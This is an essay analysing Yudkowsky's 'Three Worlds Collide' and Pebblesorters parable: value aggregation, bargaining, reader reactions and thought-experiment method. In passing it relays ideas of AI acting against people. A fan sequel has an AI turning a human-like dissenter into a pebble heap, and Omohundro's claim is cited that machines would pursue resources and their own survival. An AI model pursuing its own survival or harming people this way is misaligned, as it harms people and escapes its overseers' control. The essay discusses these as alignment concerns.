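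Reversibility helps the humans' case less than it might seem. Death is permanent, while the Superhappies could presumably give people back their pain. The altered humans wouldn't ask to be changed back, but neither would the Babyeater children whose minds the crew planned to change.

A better rule is that rescuers should change no more than they must to save the victims. It permits humans to stop the Babyeaters from eating conscious children. It also favours the Superhappies' solution, in which the young become conscious only after the hunt, over the crew's plan to sterilise the adults and imprison or kill those who resist. Applied to humans, it would allow the Superhappies to relieve children's pain, but not to redesign adult love or make anyone eat infants. So humans can consistently resist most of the reform, but not pain relief for the child with the broken finger.

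### How to merge two sets of values

The Superhappies also present their merger of the three species' preferences as a fair exchange, which needs a different defence from a rescue. In mathematical terms, a utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the species prefers. The simplest merged utility function is a weighted sum:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃

Here U₁, U₂ and U₃ are the three species' utility functions, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if a group's preferences are consistent in certain ways, and respect whatever its members unanimously prefer, they must take this form. His theorem doesn't determine the weights.

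Caspar Oesterheld, writing about cooperation between civilisations that may never meet, argues that they would gain most if they all maximised the same impartially weighted sum of their values. Such an agreement governs how the parties act. The Lady 3rd also wants each species to change what it desires. Most treaties don't require this, just as two people who share a flat can agree on when to play music without learning to like each other's records.

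One reader of the fifth part wondered what would happen to aliens so willing to compromise if they kept meeting new species. The answer depends on how they merge. Suppose species A and B merge with a weight of 1/2 each. They then meet species C and, acting as one party, merge equally with it. C gets 1/2, and A and B are left with 1/4 each. If all three had met on the same day, each would have had 1/3. C gets a larger share only because it arrived later, since each species' values are no better or worse in one case than in the other.

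If this continues, A loses half its weight at every meeting, so a starting weight of 1 falls to 1/2ⁿ after n meetings. The species could avoid this by dividing the weight equally among all that have joined so far, which would leave A with 1/(n + 1).

| Meetings | A's weight if each merger is half and half | A's weight if all species share equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
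| 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/11 |

Under the half-and-half rule, A's original values count for less than a tenth of one per cent after ten meetings. Any species that foresaw this would try to hide until everyone else had merged. Equal shares would remove that incentive, but a species could then claim two shares by splitting in two before the negotiations. Weighting by population would reward whoever bred fastest. The Superhappy ship, growing at 2% an hour, would be about 28 times as large after a week. Yudkowsky considered including an argument about population and expansion rates in the story, but left it out mainly because it raises the question of what happens if one side firmly commits to expanding even faster.

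### Exaggeration and force

Even with equal weights, the species have to agree on a scale. Multiplying all of a species' numbers by two doesn't change which outcomes it prefers, so its own behaviour would look exactly the same. But it changes the sum. Suppose humans and Superhappies are choosing between three policies on pain, with these invented numbers:

| Policy | Humans | Superhappies | Sum | Sum if Superhappies double theirs | Sum if humans treble theirs |
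|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pain | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Off unless an adult turns it on | 8 | 5 | 13 | 18 | 29 |
| Abolish pain | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The switch has the highest total score on the original numbers, but abolition wins if the Superhappies double their scores, and letting everyone keep pain wins if humans triple theirs. The parties could agree that each must score its favourite policy 10 and its least favourite 0, but the Superhappies could still claim that the switch was worth only 1 to them. The switch would then total 9 and lose to both abolition and letting everyone keep pain.

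*Babyeater's Dilemma*, a LessWrong thread about when alien species should compromise, avoids this problem by assuming that the species have common knowledge of each other's utility functions, meaning that each knows the others' preferences, knows that the others know its own, and so on. The species in the novella don't have this common knowledge, and the Superhappies don't lie, so humans would have an advantage if they were willing to exaggerate. One reader suggested that humans go further and threaten to hurt themselves until the Superhappies, who feel others' pain, improved the offer.

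A bargain also depends on what each side can expect if it fails. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a hypothetical fight between animal welfarists and deep ecologists over the future of nature. If each side has a 50% chance of winning everything, and winning is worth 100, each can expect 50 from a fight. Both might do better with a compromise, perhaps involving lifelike robot animals that stop being conscious when something eats them. The Superhappies' plan for the Babyeaters' young is almost the same idea.

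Now suppose the ecologists have a 99% chance of winning. They will refuse any deal worth less than 99 to them, while the welfarists, who can expect only 1, should accept almost anything. Both sides may still prefer the resulting deal to a fight, so mutual benefit doesn't show that the deal is fair. The Babyeaters and humans are in the welfarists' position. The humans gain an alternative only when they discover that a starship can blow up a star.

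The terms of the compromise are uneven, even if Akon is right that the Superhappies are fair-minded and would have proposed the same terms without the upper hand. The Superhappies insist that their total pleasure mustn't fall significantly, which protects what they care about most. The Babyeaters, whose whole theory of literature is that stories are about personal sacrifice and loss, get no such protection. Several readers thought that jokes and art from the Superhappies were too little in return for a change in human nature. Another argued that the Babyeaters' refusal was evidence of unfairness, because fair-minded Babyeaters would never have proposed such a deal if they had been stronger.

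Readers also asked whether the Superhappies had betrayed the spirit of cooperation by destroying the Babyeaters' ship. Yudkowsky replied that, from the Superhappies' standpoint, they had offered the fully cooperative option, and "in refusing that bargain, the Babyeaters had already defected." This explains the Superhappies' view but stretches the meaning of "defected." In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player is free to choose, and defecting means exploiting the other player or guarding against exploitation. The Babyeaters had attacked neither of the other two ships; they had only turned down an offer. One reader asked what we would say if advanced Babyeaters had made a one-sided offer to weaker Superhappies and then destroyed their ship for declining it.

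An offer isn't an invitation to cooperate if the side making it will impose the terms whatever the answer. The Superhappies might still be justified in using force to save the children, just as a police officer may stop a murder without the murderer's agreement. But that justification comes from the children's need, not from the offer, and it covers only what the children need, which doesn't include removing embarrassment from adult Babyeaters or from humans.

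Another problem with Akon's acceptance is that he can't speak for all humankind. The Lady 3rd thinks this hardly matters, because he isn't an exceptional decision-maker and his choice strongly indicates what other humans will choose. A commenter on *The Super Happy People* compared this to asking Columbus to speak for all of Eurasia. Even if she is right about what the others would choose, they haven't agreed to it.

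## How did readers react to the two stories?

Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about the Superhappies' offer and about much else in the two stories. Most of the evidence is in comments written between 2008 and 2013, with a few later threads. The comments show the range of reactions but not how common each one was, because people who comment on a philosophy blog aren't typical readers, and those who give up on a story usually say nothing. One exception was botogol, who wrote after three parts of the novella that the blog had "truly jumped the shark". Yudkowsky didn't poll his readers, and when he invited them to settle which ending was true, he warned that it wouldn't be "as easy as a vote".

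### What readers thought the parable meant

Readers of *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* understood the parable in different ways. One reader suspected this and asked, "I wonder—did we all understand this parable in the same way?"

Allan Crossman thought the main point was that believing in an objective morality is "positively dangerous" for anyone building an AI, because they will expect a clever machine to work out what is right and won't bother to make it friendly. Someone replied that "dangerous" was only Crossman's opinion. They argued that if anything really matters, the AI will discover it, and if nothing does, then being made into paperclips doesn't matter either. However, even if nothing matters objectively, being made into paperclips would still matter to the people it happened to.

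Other readers sided with the Heap Relativists. One said that of course there is no right way to sort pebbles, but didn't find this comforting. This reader argued that if AIs did discover an absolute morality, they might decide it required them to be considerate only to other AIs, just as many people think morality covers humans and not animals.

Another reader came to a conclusion that Yudkowsky was trying to prevent. This reader argued that all human ambitions might look like pebble-sorting to a superior mind. A modern person stranded among Neanderthals wouldn't be obliged to devote their life to preserving the Neanderthal way of living, the reader said, so a better mind wouldn't be obliged to preserve ours. It seemed more rational to this reader to build such a mind as quickly as possible. Others asked by what standard that mind would be better.

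A sceptic thought the comparison with humans failed because the Pebblesorters are merely bad at mathematics ("If only they were smarter, all their disagreements would go away"), whereas humans have no shared standard to discover. Another reader gave the example of pigs, which some people see as machines for turning corn into meat and others see as the moral equals of humans. This reader held a view in between, admitted that both extremes were more consistent, and couldn't see how anyone would convince the others, even in principle. A third remarked that humanity has never had a philosopher like At'gra'len'ley, who ended a war with two heaps of pebbles.

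Others concluded that people should make their intuitive standards explicit. One reader said that if the Pebblesorters had worked out the pattern behind their verdicts, they could have applied it to large heaps and programmed it into their AI, instead of hoping that the machine would share their intuitions. This is sensible advice if there is a single pattern to find, which the reader with the pigs doubted. ShardPhoenix suggested something similar but thought the analogy strained, since human morality is surely more complicated than "prime numbers = good". The reader who had missed the primes learned about them from that comment, and felt that missing them supported Yudkowsky's point "in some way which I can't notice on my own either."

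### Taking the Pebblesorters' side

Some readers began to think like Pebblesorters. One felt "genuine horror and revulsion" at the idea of an AI making heaps of 8, "Because, well… 2!" The same reader asked whether we should send missionaries to tell the Pebblesorters that it is wrong to murder someone for building a heap of 15. Someone replied that perhaps the builder just hadn't finished. Another said the ethically responsible thing would have been to keep separate heaps of 13 and 2 until the last two pebbles turned up to make 17, which is prime.

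In another joke, a Pebblesorter sage teaches that all heaps are transient and that the path to enlightenment is to build none. The other Pebblesorters kill him. "As well they Pebblesorter::should have!" Yudkowsky replied. His wording startled a reader who hadn't expected him to use "should" that way, even with the label. Yudkowsky apologised and said he couldn't find another way to form the sentence.

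One response was a sequel in which a young researcher realises that the Pebblesorters can build an AI around the common core of all their judgements. A traditionalist objects that the Great Book already contains every argument about heaps of up to 1957 pebbles. The researcher replies that the AI could also judge new heaps, such as one of 300,007. A Heap Relativist asks why anyone should privilege what Pebblesorters want. The researcher answers much as Yudkowsky would, that "right" simply means the computation Pebblesorters use to judge heaps, so humans, who might be just as happy with nine pebbles, aren't right. The researcher builds the AI, and it works perfectly. The Heap Relativist, the last survivor, is enlightened as the AI begins to turn the Relativist's body into a heap of 300,007 pebbles.

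In the original parable, the danger is that the AI won't care about correct heaps, whereas the AI in the sequel cares only about them, as its makers did, at least according to their philosophers. One commenter expected a Pebblesorter-friendly AI to prevent murder because dead Pebblesorters can't sort pebbles, but that would protect them only while the AI needed their help. Another thought humans would be safer with an AI that shared their values, since "humans value humans, among other things".

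A similar exchange concerned coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A reader supposed that such an AI, built for Pebblesorters, would sort pebbles, and asked whether the proposal could therefore "malfunction pretty badly". Someone else had assumed that sorting pebbles would show the proposal was working well.

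### What readers would have done

Readers of *Three Worlds Collide* had a definite decision to argue about, and they argued about it in detail.

Some readers would have accepted the Superhappies' proposal. Aleksei said the Superhappies were expanding so fast that they would probably find humanity again soon, whatever the crew destroyed. Yudkowsky replied that no known star can be seen from any other in the story's universe, so a second meeting was very unlikely. Psy-Kosh preferred the Normal Ending as long as removing pain had no hidden side effects and the infants that humans ate had never been conscious. If the infants were conscious, Psy-Kosh said, the right response was to "blow up Huygens twice as hard". Tyrrell would have declined the changes if they were simply a gift, but couldn't prefer the deaths of 15 billion people to them. Another reader wanted the Superhappies' technology in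 case the next aliens were less friendly.

Grant objected that there might be 15 trillion humans altogether, in which case the suicides after humanity accepted the Superhappies' offer could outnumber the deaths at Huygens. That would happen if only one person in a thousand committed suicide, a far smaller share than on the ship in the Normal Ending.

Those who wanted to destroy a star disagreed about which one. A reader called simon would have blown up the meeting place and abandoned the Babyeater children, remarking, "I spend money on ice cream instead of saving starving children in Africa". Nick Tarleton answered that simon's behaving this way didn't show that it was right. Others suggested destroying the Sun, because Earth was the hub of the human network and aliens who found one fragment of humanity couldn't then reach the rest. Yudkowsky seems to have considered this too. When simon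 asked him why he had thought of blowing up Earth before Huygens, Yudkowsky said Huygens hadn't crossed his mind.

Several readers thought the explosion would be more useful as a threat. The crew could warn the Superhappies that their route to the Babyeaters would be cut off unless they agreed to leave humanity alone. One reader wanted to booby-trap as many inhabited systems as possible, with automatic detonators so that the Superhappies would know humans couldn't lose their nerve. Another suggested that the Confessor stun himself, to show that nobody sane was in charge. A critic called it crazy to try blackmail with a single ship that couldn't contact the rest of humanity. The threat would also use the Babyeater children as hostages, since it would work only if the Superhappies cared more than the humans did about rescuing them.

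Some readers wanted the three species to leave one another alone, and one was furious that nobody on the ship considered it. In a later discussion, another reader argued that humans would be entitled to treat the Superhappies as mortal enemies, that Babyeaters would be equally entitled to treat humans that way, and that the three species should therefore deal with one another only by mutual consent. This position is consistent, but it would let the Babyeaters go on eating their children.

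A few readers preferred the Babyeaters to the Superhappies and proposed allying with them, because the Babyeaters at least understood honour and sacrifice. Another reader reminded them how many Babyeaters were in agony. If each adult eats about ten children a year and each child takes a month to die, there are 10 ÷ 12, or about 0.83, dying children for every adult, which is 45% of the two groups combined.

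One commenter was surprised that such similar people could disagree so completely about which aliens and which ending they preferred, and concluded that real aliens might be far stranger than either species. Yudkowsky said he had made the Superhappies as nice as aliens could be while remaining "irrevocably opposed to human values", and that some readers had ended up agreeing with them. He wondered how that would turn out in real life.

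### The discussion on Peter Watts's blog

Watts's *In Praise of Baby-Eating* expressed delight that the aliens weren't "wrinkly-headed sock puppets". Some of his readers were less impressed. One pointed out that Murray Leinster had used game theory in a first-contact story in 1945, and that Iain M. Banks had already written about intelligent aliens who hunt their own young.

DB Ellis thought the Babyeaters were simply wrong and that the Superhappies overreacted to mild suffering. Someone replied that "mild" depends on what a person is used to, since two bowls of rice a day would be a windfall to some people and a hardship to Bill Gates. Ellis agreed, but said this was a reason to judge suffering by how it feels to the sufferer, not by how much it revolts an observer. By that test, the children who are eaten count at least as much as the survivor who defends the custom. Ellis suggested that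 the Superhappies use their technology to make adult Babyeaters feel the children's agony directly, though even that might not change the adults' minds.

Another reader felt nothing for the children. This reader doubted that a crew who couldn't make sense of their own ship's markets could be trusted to interpret an entire alien archive, and suggested that the Babyeaters might have believed every victim went to a heaven where "All the Babies are Made of Chocolate". Ellis replied that readers are meant to assume the translation is good, and called the lack of sympathy a form of selective sociopathy.

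The best criticism of the plot came from a reader who thought the dilemma lost much of its interest when the Superhappies arrived. Until then, the humans had to choose between tolerating the winnowing and fighting a war to stop it. Afterwards, the Superhappies would stop it for them, and the True Ending depends on their doing so.

### What are the Babyeaters supposed to teach?

Years later, a reader who had just finished the novella asked on LessWrong what its metaethical message was. The reader had looked up moral naturalism in an encyclopedia but couldn't find any moral facts in the story that were independent of anyone's mind, so the story seemed closer to nihilism. The reader suggested that religious people and atheists, or Fox News and CNN viewers, might be Babyeaters to one another. Another user thought this comparison showed a lack of imagination about how different aliens could be.

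In the fullest answer, a reader described an ethical system as a rule for ranking all possible outcomes. Three outcomes, for example, can be ranked in six ways, and humans, Babyeaters and Superhappies each follow a different ranking. If we use "moral" as the name of the human ranking, it is an objective fact that the Babyeaters' ranking isn't moral. A critic asked whether we could do more than attach a label, and whether we could find the one true ranking. Someone else asked how we would know if we had found it. The exchange is a fair summary of Yudkowsky's theory and the main complaint about it.

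Two readers in the same thread argued about whether the human characters were believable. One expected real people to condemn the Babyeaters loudly and do nothing, as they do about terrible abuse in their own cities. The other found this too cynical. In the story, Yudkowsky has the Confessor express the cynical view. The Confessor tells Akon that he would be astounded by "what human beings will just let go on", but Akon doesn't believe him.

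### Complaints about arguing through fiction

In a comment on the epilogue, Hanson (2009) objected to using fiction to make moral arguments. People's moral beliefs are inconsistent, he wrote, so a good writer can change them by choosing which dilemmas to present and in what order. He assumed Yudkowsky had chosen his dilemmas to lead readers towards his own beliefs, and saw no reason to think those were better than any other novelist's. He would rather have his morals influenced by explicit academic argument.

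After reading five parts of the novella, one reader agreed with Yudkowsky more than before and took that as a sign of manipulation, comparing the story to Ayn Rand's philosophical novels. Another reader more or less agreed with the story's point, then woke up screaming about half a year later with the thought, "It's WRONG to be right!"

A commenter called Faré complained that the characters all seemed to share a hidden premise, that people have a moral duty to minimise everyone else's pain. He thought this ridiculous. An essay would normally have to defend such a premise. Readers of a story may instead absorb it from the characters, although Faré did not.

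Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, which retells the pebble parable with birds. They said nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story, which makes the premises hard to identify and reply to.

### The dispute about consent

Readers argued most fiercely about a few lines in the fourth part, *Interlude with the Confessor*. The Confessor tells Akon that when younger people legalised rape, those who remembered the old world thought the future had gone wrong and nearly tried to overthrow the government. Akon, trying not to smile, asks how much money the Confessor lost betting on a disaster. Both men conclude that the Confessor must never be allowed to make decisions for humanity, which explains why the old advise and the young lead in their society. One commenter said readers were also meant to find this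 change in human values as abhorrent as anything the Superhappies might do to us.

Many did, but they also blamed Yudkowsky for how he had written it. One wished he had thought about how rape is used to torture and dominate women before mentioning it casually in a badly explained line. A commenter called Sullivan predicted that the example would make many women too uncomfortable to discuss it as a pure hypothetical, while a typical male reader could be shocked and still enjoy the speculation. He thought an example that worked the other way round should be possible, but said male bloggers never seemed to choose one.

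Defenders of the story said the future would certainly contain things that shock us, just as our time would shock people from earlier centuries. Someone who reread the story later accepted this but thought legalised rape was a bad example, because it takes away a protection, while many of the changes that offended past generations gave people more rights.

Yudkowsky said that the people in his story had only moved the boundaries of consent. He suggested that they might see kissing someone against their will as a serious violation, more like posting a naked photograph of someone online today than like rape as we know it. He admitted that none of this was in the story. Readers suggested further details, such as personal security robots or a right to sex modelled on freedom of speech, and someone then asked what would happen if twelve people wanted the same person at once. The chapter now ends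 with a note from Yudkowsky supporting the present legal definition of rape.

He also admitted to a "hidden motive" for including the conversation, related to a different story. According to a later commenter, he wouldn't say more about that story because readers had reacted so badly to this one. At the time, he said the reaction hadn't been as bad as he feared. When MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Interlude with the Confessor*, reopened discussion of the chapter, a reader named Edmund asked Yudkowsky whether his thinking about consent had changed, and whether the chapter would be better if it discussed consent at more length or left it out.

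The passage about legalized rape may have weakened the story's case for refusing the Superhappies. One reader who sided almost completely with the Superhappies said that it wasn't as if the humans were moral, "with rape legalized."

### Where the stories went next

The Finnish translation of the parable is on pages 190 to 192 of Kaj's book, and Yudkowsky was pleased to learn the Finnish for "KABOOM!" Rational Animations released its film of the parable in January 2023, which brought it to people who had never read the blog.

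The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the Babyeaters in his essay "Deep atheism and AI risk" (2024). By "deep atheism" he means a basic distrust of both nature and intelligence as sources of goodness, an outlook he finds in Yudkowsky. The Babyeaters suit that theme because they were shaped by nature and are highly intelligent, but neither protects their children. Within days, a commenter on the essay had linked to the Pebblesorters story.

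About ninety posts and comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum link to the Pebblesorters parable, and many of them aren't mainly about AI. People have cited it in discussions of abortion, theism and, in October 2025, what humanity learned from COVID-19. In June 2025 someone used it to reply to a post arguing that superintelligence poses no existential threat, a belief most Pebblesorters would share. The February 2026 post that doubted whether conscious Pebblesorters were possible was less well received, with a score of minus three.

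## Where do the stories mislead?

Someone who finishes *Three Worlds Collide* agreeing with Yudkowsky may have followed an argument or may only have reacted to the screaming children, and it is hard for the reader to tell which. Dennett's test for an intuition pump can help the reader find out, by changing one feature of the story at a time and checking whether the judgement stays the same.

### Turning the knobs

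Dennett got the test from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, with whom he edited *The Mind's I* (1981). Hofstadter advised him to treat a thought experiment as a device with many settings and "turn all the knobs". *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, a LessWrong post that collects Dennett's remarks, lists five knobs that the two men found on Searle's Chinese Room: the material of the system, its accuracy, its size, the sort of being inside it, and how fast that being works. Searle describes a man with "bits of paper", which makes the system sound small. If readers picture the vast program that a real conversation in Chinese would need, it is less obvious that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

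Hofstadter once misquoted Searle's phrase as "a few slips", and Searle complained that this completely misrepresented his argument. Dennett replied that readers ought to know if such a small change could stop a thought experiment from working.

Every thought experiment simplifies, so a judgement that shifts isn't necessarily worthless. Dennett and Hofstadter ask what each simplification is for. Some only remove irrelevant detail, as when Galileo ignored friction. But if the simplification itself produces the judgement, they say we should mistrust the conclusion. Each conclusion needs its own test, because a simplification that is harmless for one can undermine another.

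Brockman (1996), in *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"*, quotes Dennett as saying that intuition pumps are stories, not arguments, and are fine if people use them correctly. Even a judgement that survives every change to a story could be false. Williams and Barwich (2025) explain in *Science as Intuition Pump* that Dennett gave intuitions no privileged status and expected science to revise them. But a reader can take more than hunches from a thought experiment, because people can see some truths, such as 19 × 103 = 1957, without intuition. *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking, by Daniel C. Dennett*, a Times Higher Education review of his 2013 book, objects that thought experiments often appeal to conceptual truths and to consistency.

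### What if correct heaps had no simple rule?

Readers can conclude from the Pebblesorters parable that a clever machine might not care about correct heaps. They can also conclude that Biko really was wrong about 91, and that human moral questions have answers in the same way. Many readers also come away feeling that human values are as silly as heaps.

Yudkowsky doesn't think human values follow a simple rule. In a 2007 essay he called people "godshatter", meaning that evolution, which selects only for leaving descendants, gave us many separate desires instead of that single aim. A commenter on *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* used the same word to explain why we shouldn't expect a human At'gra'len'ley.

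Suppose a heap's correctness depends on its beauty as well as its number. Biko's original heap, with its 91 gemstones of different colours, then has beauty in its favour. A philosopher who puts 7 pebbles next to 13 shows that 91 is a bad number, but Biko's admirers can accept this and still think the beauty makes up for it. If nothing fixes how much beauty is enough, the dispute may have no answer, and in that case the Relativists are right about this heap. They are still wrong to say that no heap is really incorrect, because a dull heap of 8 has neither beauty nor a good number.

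The conclusion that every dispute has an answer depends on the rule being simple. That simplicity only makes the conclusion about machines easier to see, since a machine would have no more reason to care about a complicated standard than about a simple one.

### What if only half the species shared the rule?

Another commenter asked whether Yudkowsky was claiming that everyone's moral preferences are fundamentally the same, so that two sufficiently wise and patient people could settle any dispute, and added that this would certainly be convenient for anyone trying to build a friendly AI.

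Suppose instead that half the Pebblesorters respond to prime numbers and half to odd numbers, and that neither half knows it. They agree that 3, 5 and 7 are correct and that 4, 6 and 8 aren't, but they disagree about 2 and 9. Of the 99 heap sizes from 2 to 100, they disagree about 26. They disagree more often about larger heaps because primes become rarer and odd numbers don't. Between 1,900 and 2,000 there are 50 odd numbers and only 13 primes.

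Both 91 and 1957 are odd. If Biko belonged to the odd-number half, he made no mistake by his own rule, and the scattering of his heaps was a victory for the other half, not the discovery of an error. At'gra'len'ley's two heaps would have persuaded only the Pebblesorters who cared about primes. Each half could still make mistakes by its own rule, and a machine might follow neither rule.

We can tell the two species apart by what they argue about. In the parable, educated Pebblesorters argue only about large heaps, while in the divided species even the cleverest would argue about 9 forever. Some human disputes are about complicated cases, like the large heaps. But people have also argued for well over two thousand years about a fairly simple case, whether it is wrong to kill an animal for food. That looks more like the argument about 9, though it doesn't prove that humans have two rules, because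 many of the people arguing like meat, which could bias them.

### What if the Pebblesorters had reasons?

One reader called the parable a bit of a straw man because the Pebblesorters don't try to give a reason for sorting, whereas people who work seriously on morality do. If each heap were a memorial to a dead Pebblesorter, and an incorrect heap an insult to them, the heaps would resemble a war cemetery and few people would laugh at them. Readers would also be much less inclined to feel that their own values must be silly. But the warning about AI would still apply, because the Pebblesorters' terminal value would only have moved from the heaps to the dead they commemorate, and a machine might not care about the dead.

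A practical reason to build correct heaps would make more difference. Suppose correct heaps hold back floods and incorrect ones collapse. A machine with different goals might then build correct heaps to keep its own circuits dry, and "smarter minds equal smarter heaps" would be a fairly sensible prediction. Another commenter raised a similar point, that goals are related to one another, and cited two papers by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued that machines with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as resources and their own survival.

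The warning in the Pebblesorters parable applies to things that people value for their own sake. Human morality also includes rules that are useful to almost anyone, and these are the part that strangers are most likely to share. Akon and the Babyeaters, for example, can keep a truce because both would rather not die. Yudkowsky left this part of morality out of the parable by choosing something as useless as pebbles.

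### What if you couldn't see the rule?

Now suppose that the approved heaps had been 4, 22, 27, 58, 85 and 94, and the rejected ones 5, 23, 28 and 86. Most readers would see no pattern and would probably side with the Relativists. But there is a pattern. The digits of 85 add up to 13. Its prime factors are 5 and 17, and their digits, 5, 1 and 7, also add up to 13. Mathematicians call composite numbers with this property Smith numbers. (The rule works only for a species that counts in tens, so it is rather parochial.)

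Hardly anyone comparing this list with one made by rolling dice could say which followed a rule. We have much the same trouble telling whether a rule lies behind our own moral verdicts. Readers of the parable can easily see that the Relativists are wrong about 91, but that doesn't mean we could easily tell whether human relativists are wrong. A commenter hoped that we are smarter than the Pebblesorters but pointed out that if we have blind spots as large as theirs, "we are by definition not seeing them."

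Readers are also outsiders because they don't care about heaps. Almost any passion looks arbitrary to someone who doesn't share it, such as a person watching a sport that bores them. Nobody can look at the whole of human morality that way, because they would have to stop minding whether children die. One reader asked why the moral of the parable wasn't that following our intuitions about correctness is futile. Someone answered that we have nothing else to judge them by: "You can't unwind past your own intuitions." Readers learn nothing about heaps from their own indifference to them, though the outsider's view may feel more objective. That indifference can't show that human values are arbitrary either.

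### What if the Babyeaters' young felt nothing?

*The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* introduces alien values and suffering victims at the same moment, so we can't easily tell which one readers are reacting to. We can separate the two by imagining versions of the story with only one of them, or neither. Nobody seems to have tested readers on all four versions, but their reactions aren't hard to guess.

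| | The adults think the deaths are holy | The adults would stop the deaths if they could |
|---|---|---|
| The young are conscious | The novella: horror and anger | A disease kills 99 children in 100: horror and pity |
| The young never become conscious | A strange sacrament: puzzlement, perhaps disgust | Fish losing their spawn: very little |

The horror of the Babyeaters story depends mainly on whether the young are conscious. The adults' values add anger, and they also mean that rescuing the young requires attacking the adults, who would welcome help if they hated the deaths. Much of what readers feel is therefore ordinary concern for victims, which would be just as strong if a disease were killing the young. This reaction is good evidence that eating conscious children is wrong, but poor evidence that meeting a species with different values would be dreadful in itself.

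The Superhappies make the same change within the story when they propose that the young become conscious only after the hunt.

The puzzle about language would remain even if the Babyeaters' young were mindless. The Babyeaters could still have a word for "good" that literally means "to eat children", and the Xenopsychologist would still have to decide how to translate it. The Confessor would also still doubt that anyone could argue them out of eating children.

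Yudkowsky describes the Babyeater children as tiny fleeing figures, like delicate snowflakes. If they were slimy and bad-tempered, the case for rescuing them would be just as strong, but fewer readers might sympathize with them.

### What if the crew had more time and more choices?

The crew aren't qualified to make their decision by their own society's standards. It takes a hundred years of practice to count as an expert, and most people change careers within fifty. The Xenopsychologist had earned the title of Lady as a psychologist of humans, but she loses it when she becomes the first person to study aliens. She has been reading about the Babyeaters for only a day, though she is humanity's leading authority on them. The title of a LessWrong post, *Three Worlds Collide assumes calibration is solved*, points to another assumption, that people's confidence matches how often they are right.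 The crew plan to remake a species based on an archive translated by a program that reported 70% confidence in its translation.

If the humans had fifty years, they could consult Earth, look for Babyeaters who doubt the winnowing, and let volunteers find out what untranslatable 2 is like. Accepting the Superhappies' terms and blowing up a star would no longer seem like their only options. But the Babyeaters kill ten children a year for every adult, so 500 children per adult would die during those fifty years. More time also wouldn't remove the difference in values, since the Babyeaters already know what the children feel.

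Yudkowsky also decides what the crew can do, and the dilemma depends on his choices. He opens by calling the setting "an impossible outcome", in which AI and molecular nanotechnology never worked. If the crew could close a starline without destroying a star, they could let the Superhappies rescue the children, then cut the route to human space without killing anyone.

A commenter on *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* (2009), an essay Yudkowsky posted just after the novella, noted that readers of the True Ending seem meant to conclude that escaping the Superhappies' changes is worth 15 billion lives at Huygens, but isn't worth destroying Earth and scattering the colonies. The harm of being changed would have to be greater than the first loss and smaller than the second. The commenter found no argument for this in the novella or in Yudkowsky's earlier essays.

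Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had presented the Superhappies' argument as well as possible, but not their ending. The True Ending has two parts, with a clever use of the prediction markets and more about the characters, while the Normal Ending has one part, which the commenter called a "pretty dull overview" of how everyone considered the future horrible. If Yudkowsky had written the Normal Ending from the point of view of a contented altered human a century later, and the True Ending from that of a family on Huygens who can't reach the starline in time, some readers would probably prefer the other ending. Their preference is therefore weak evidence about which choice was right.

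The order of the meetings matters too. If the Superhappies had arrived first, the humans would have defended their right to choose their own way of life before they thought of denying it to anyone else. They might then have been slower to propose sterilising the Babyeaters, even though the parallel between the two complaints would be the same.

| Change | What falls | What stands |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty counts as well as number | Every dispute about heaps has an answer | Some heaps are plainly incorrect, and a machine may not care |
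| Half the species follows another rule | One answer is right for all Pebblesorters | Each half can make mistakes by its own rule |
| Heaps are memorials | Sorting is silly, so our values may be too | A machine may not care about the dead |
| Heaps hold back floods | A machine with other goals has no reason to build correct heaps | It has no reason to value them for themselves |
| The reader can't see the rule | It is easy to tell that relativists are wrong | A rule may exist that nobody can state |
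| The reader cares about heaps | Sorting is obviously arbitrary | Minds that don't care about heaps are possible |
| The young never become conscious | Horror at the Babyeaters is a response to alien values | Their word for "good" is still hard to translate |
| The crew have fifty years | Humans must accept the terms or destroy a star | More evidence won't make the Babyeaters spare their children |
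| The crew have other options, or the endings get equal treatment | The ending a reader prefers is the right choice | Humans and Superhappies make parallel complaints |

### Evidence from things that never happened

Yudkowsky had already described a more general danger, treating fiction as evidence, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He was tired of people who mentioned *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* when advanced AI came up. He says they don't believe the films but treat them like historical cases, as if the events had happened on another planet.

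A forecaster can spread belief over many possibilities, but a novelist has to choose one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Novelists also choose what is entertaining. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity goes extinct without warning. A first contact in which two species swap textbooks and go home would also make a dull novella, even if most first contacts were like that.

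He measures the problem in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the remaining possibilities. He calls a future like *The Matrix* a 100-bit proposition, so someone would need about 98 bits of evidence before it was worth singling out. Only four possibilities would then remain, and a little more evidence would nearly settle the matter. Almost all the work is in finding the right possibility, and people who start from a film have skipped it.

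The Babyeaters are also a very specific possibility. They have crystal bodies, shared pens, a hundred children each, no idea of forgiveness, and a scientific method that they adopted as a moral reform. If a species had ten such features, and each had an even chance of appearing given the others, fewer than one species in a thousand would have them all. The novella can show that a species could coherently combine honour, science and love of its children with the winnowing. We would need evidence from biology to estimate how often evolution produces anything similar, and Shulman thought that evidence was unfavourable.

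Yudkowsky admits to making the mistake himself. Someone had argued that brain-computer interfaces wouldn't increase intelligence much, citing Tunç Blumenthal, a Vernor Vinge character who has advanced technology but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that Tunç didn't exist, and that he could say only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way.

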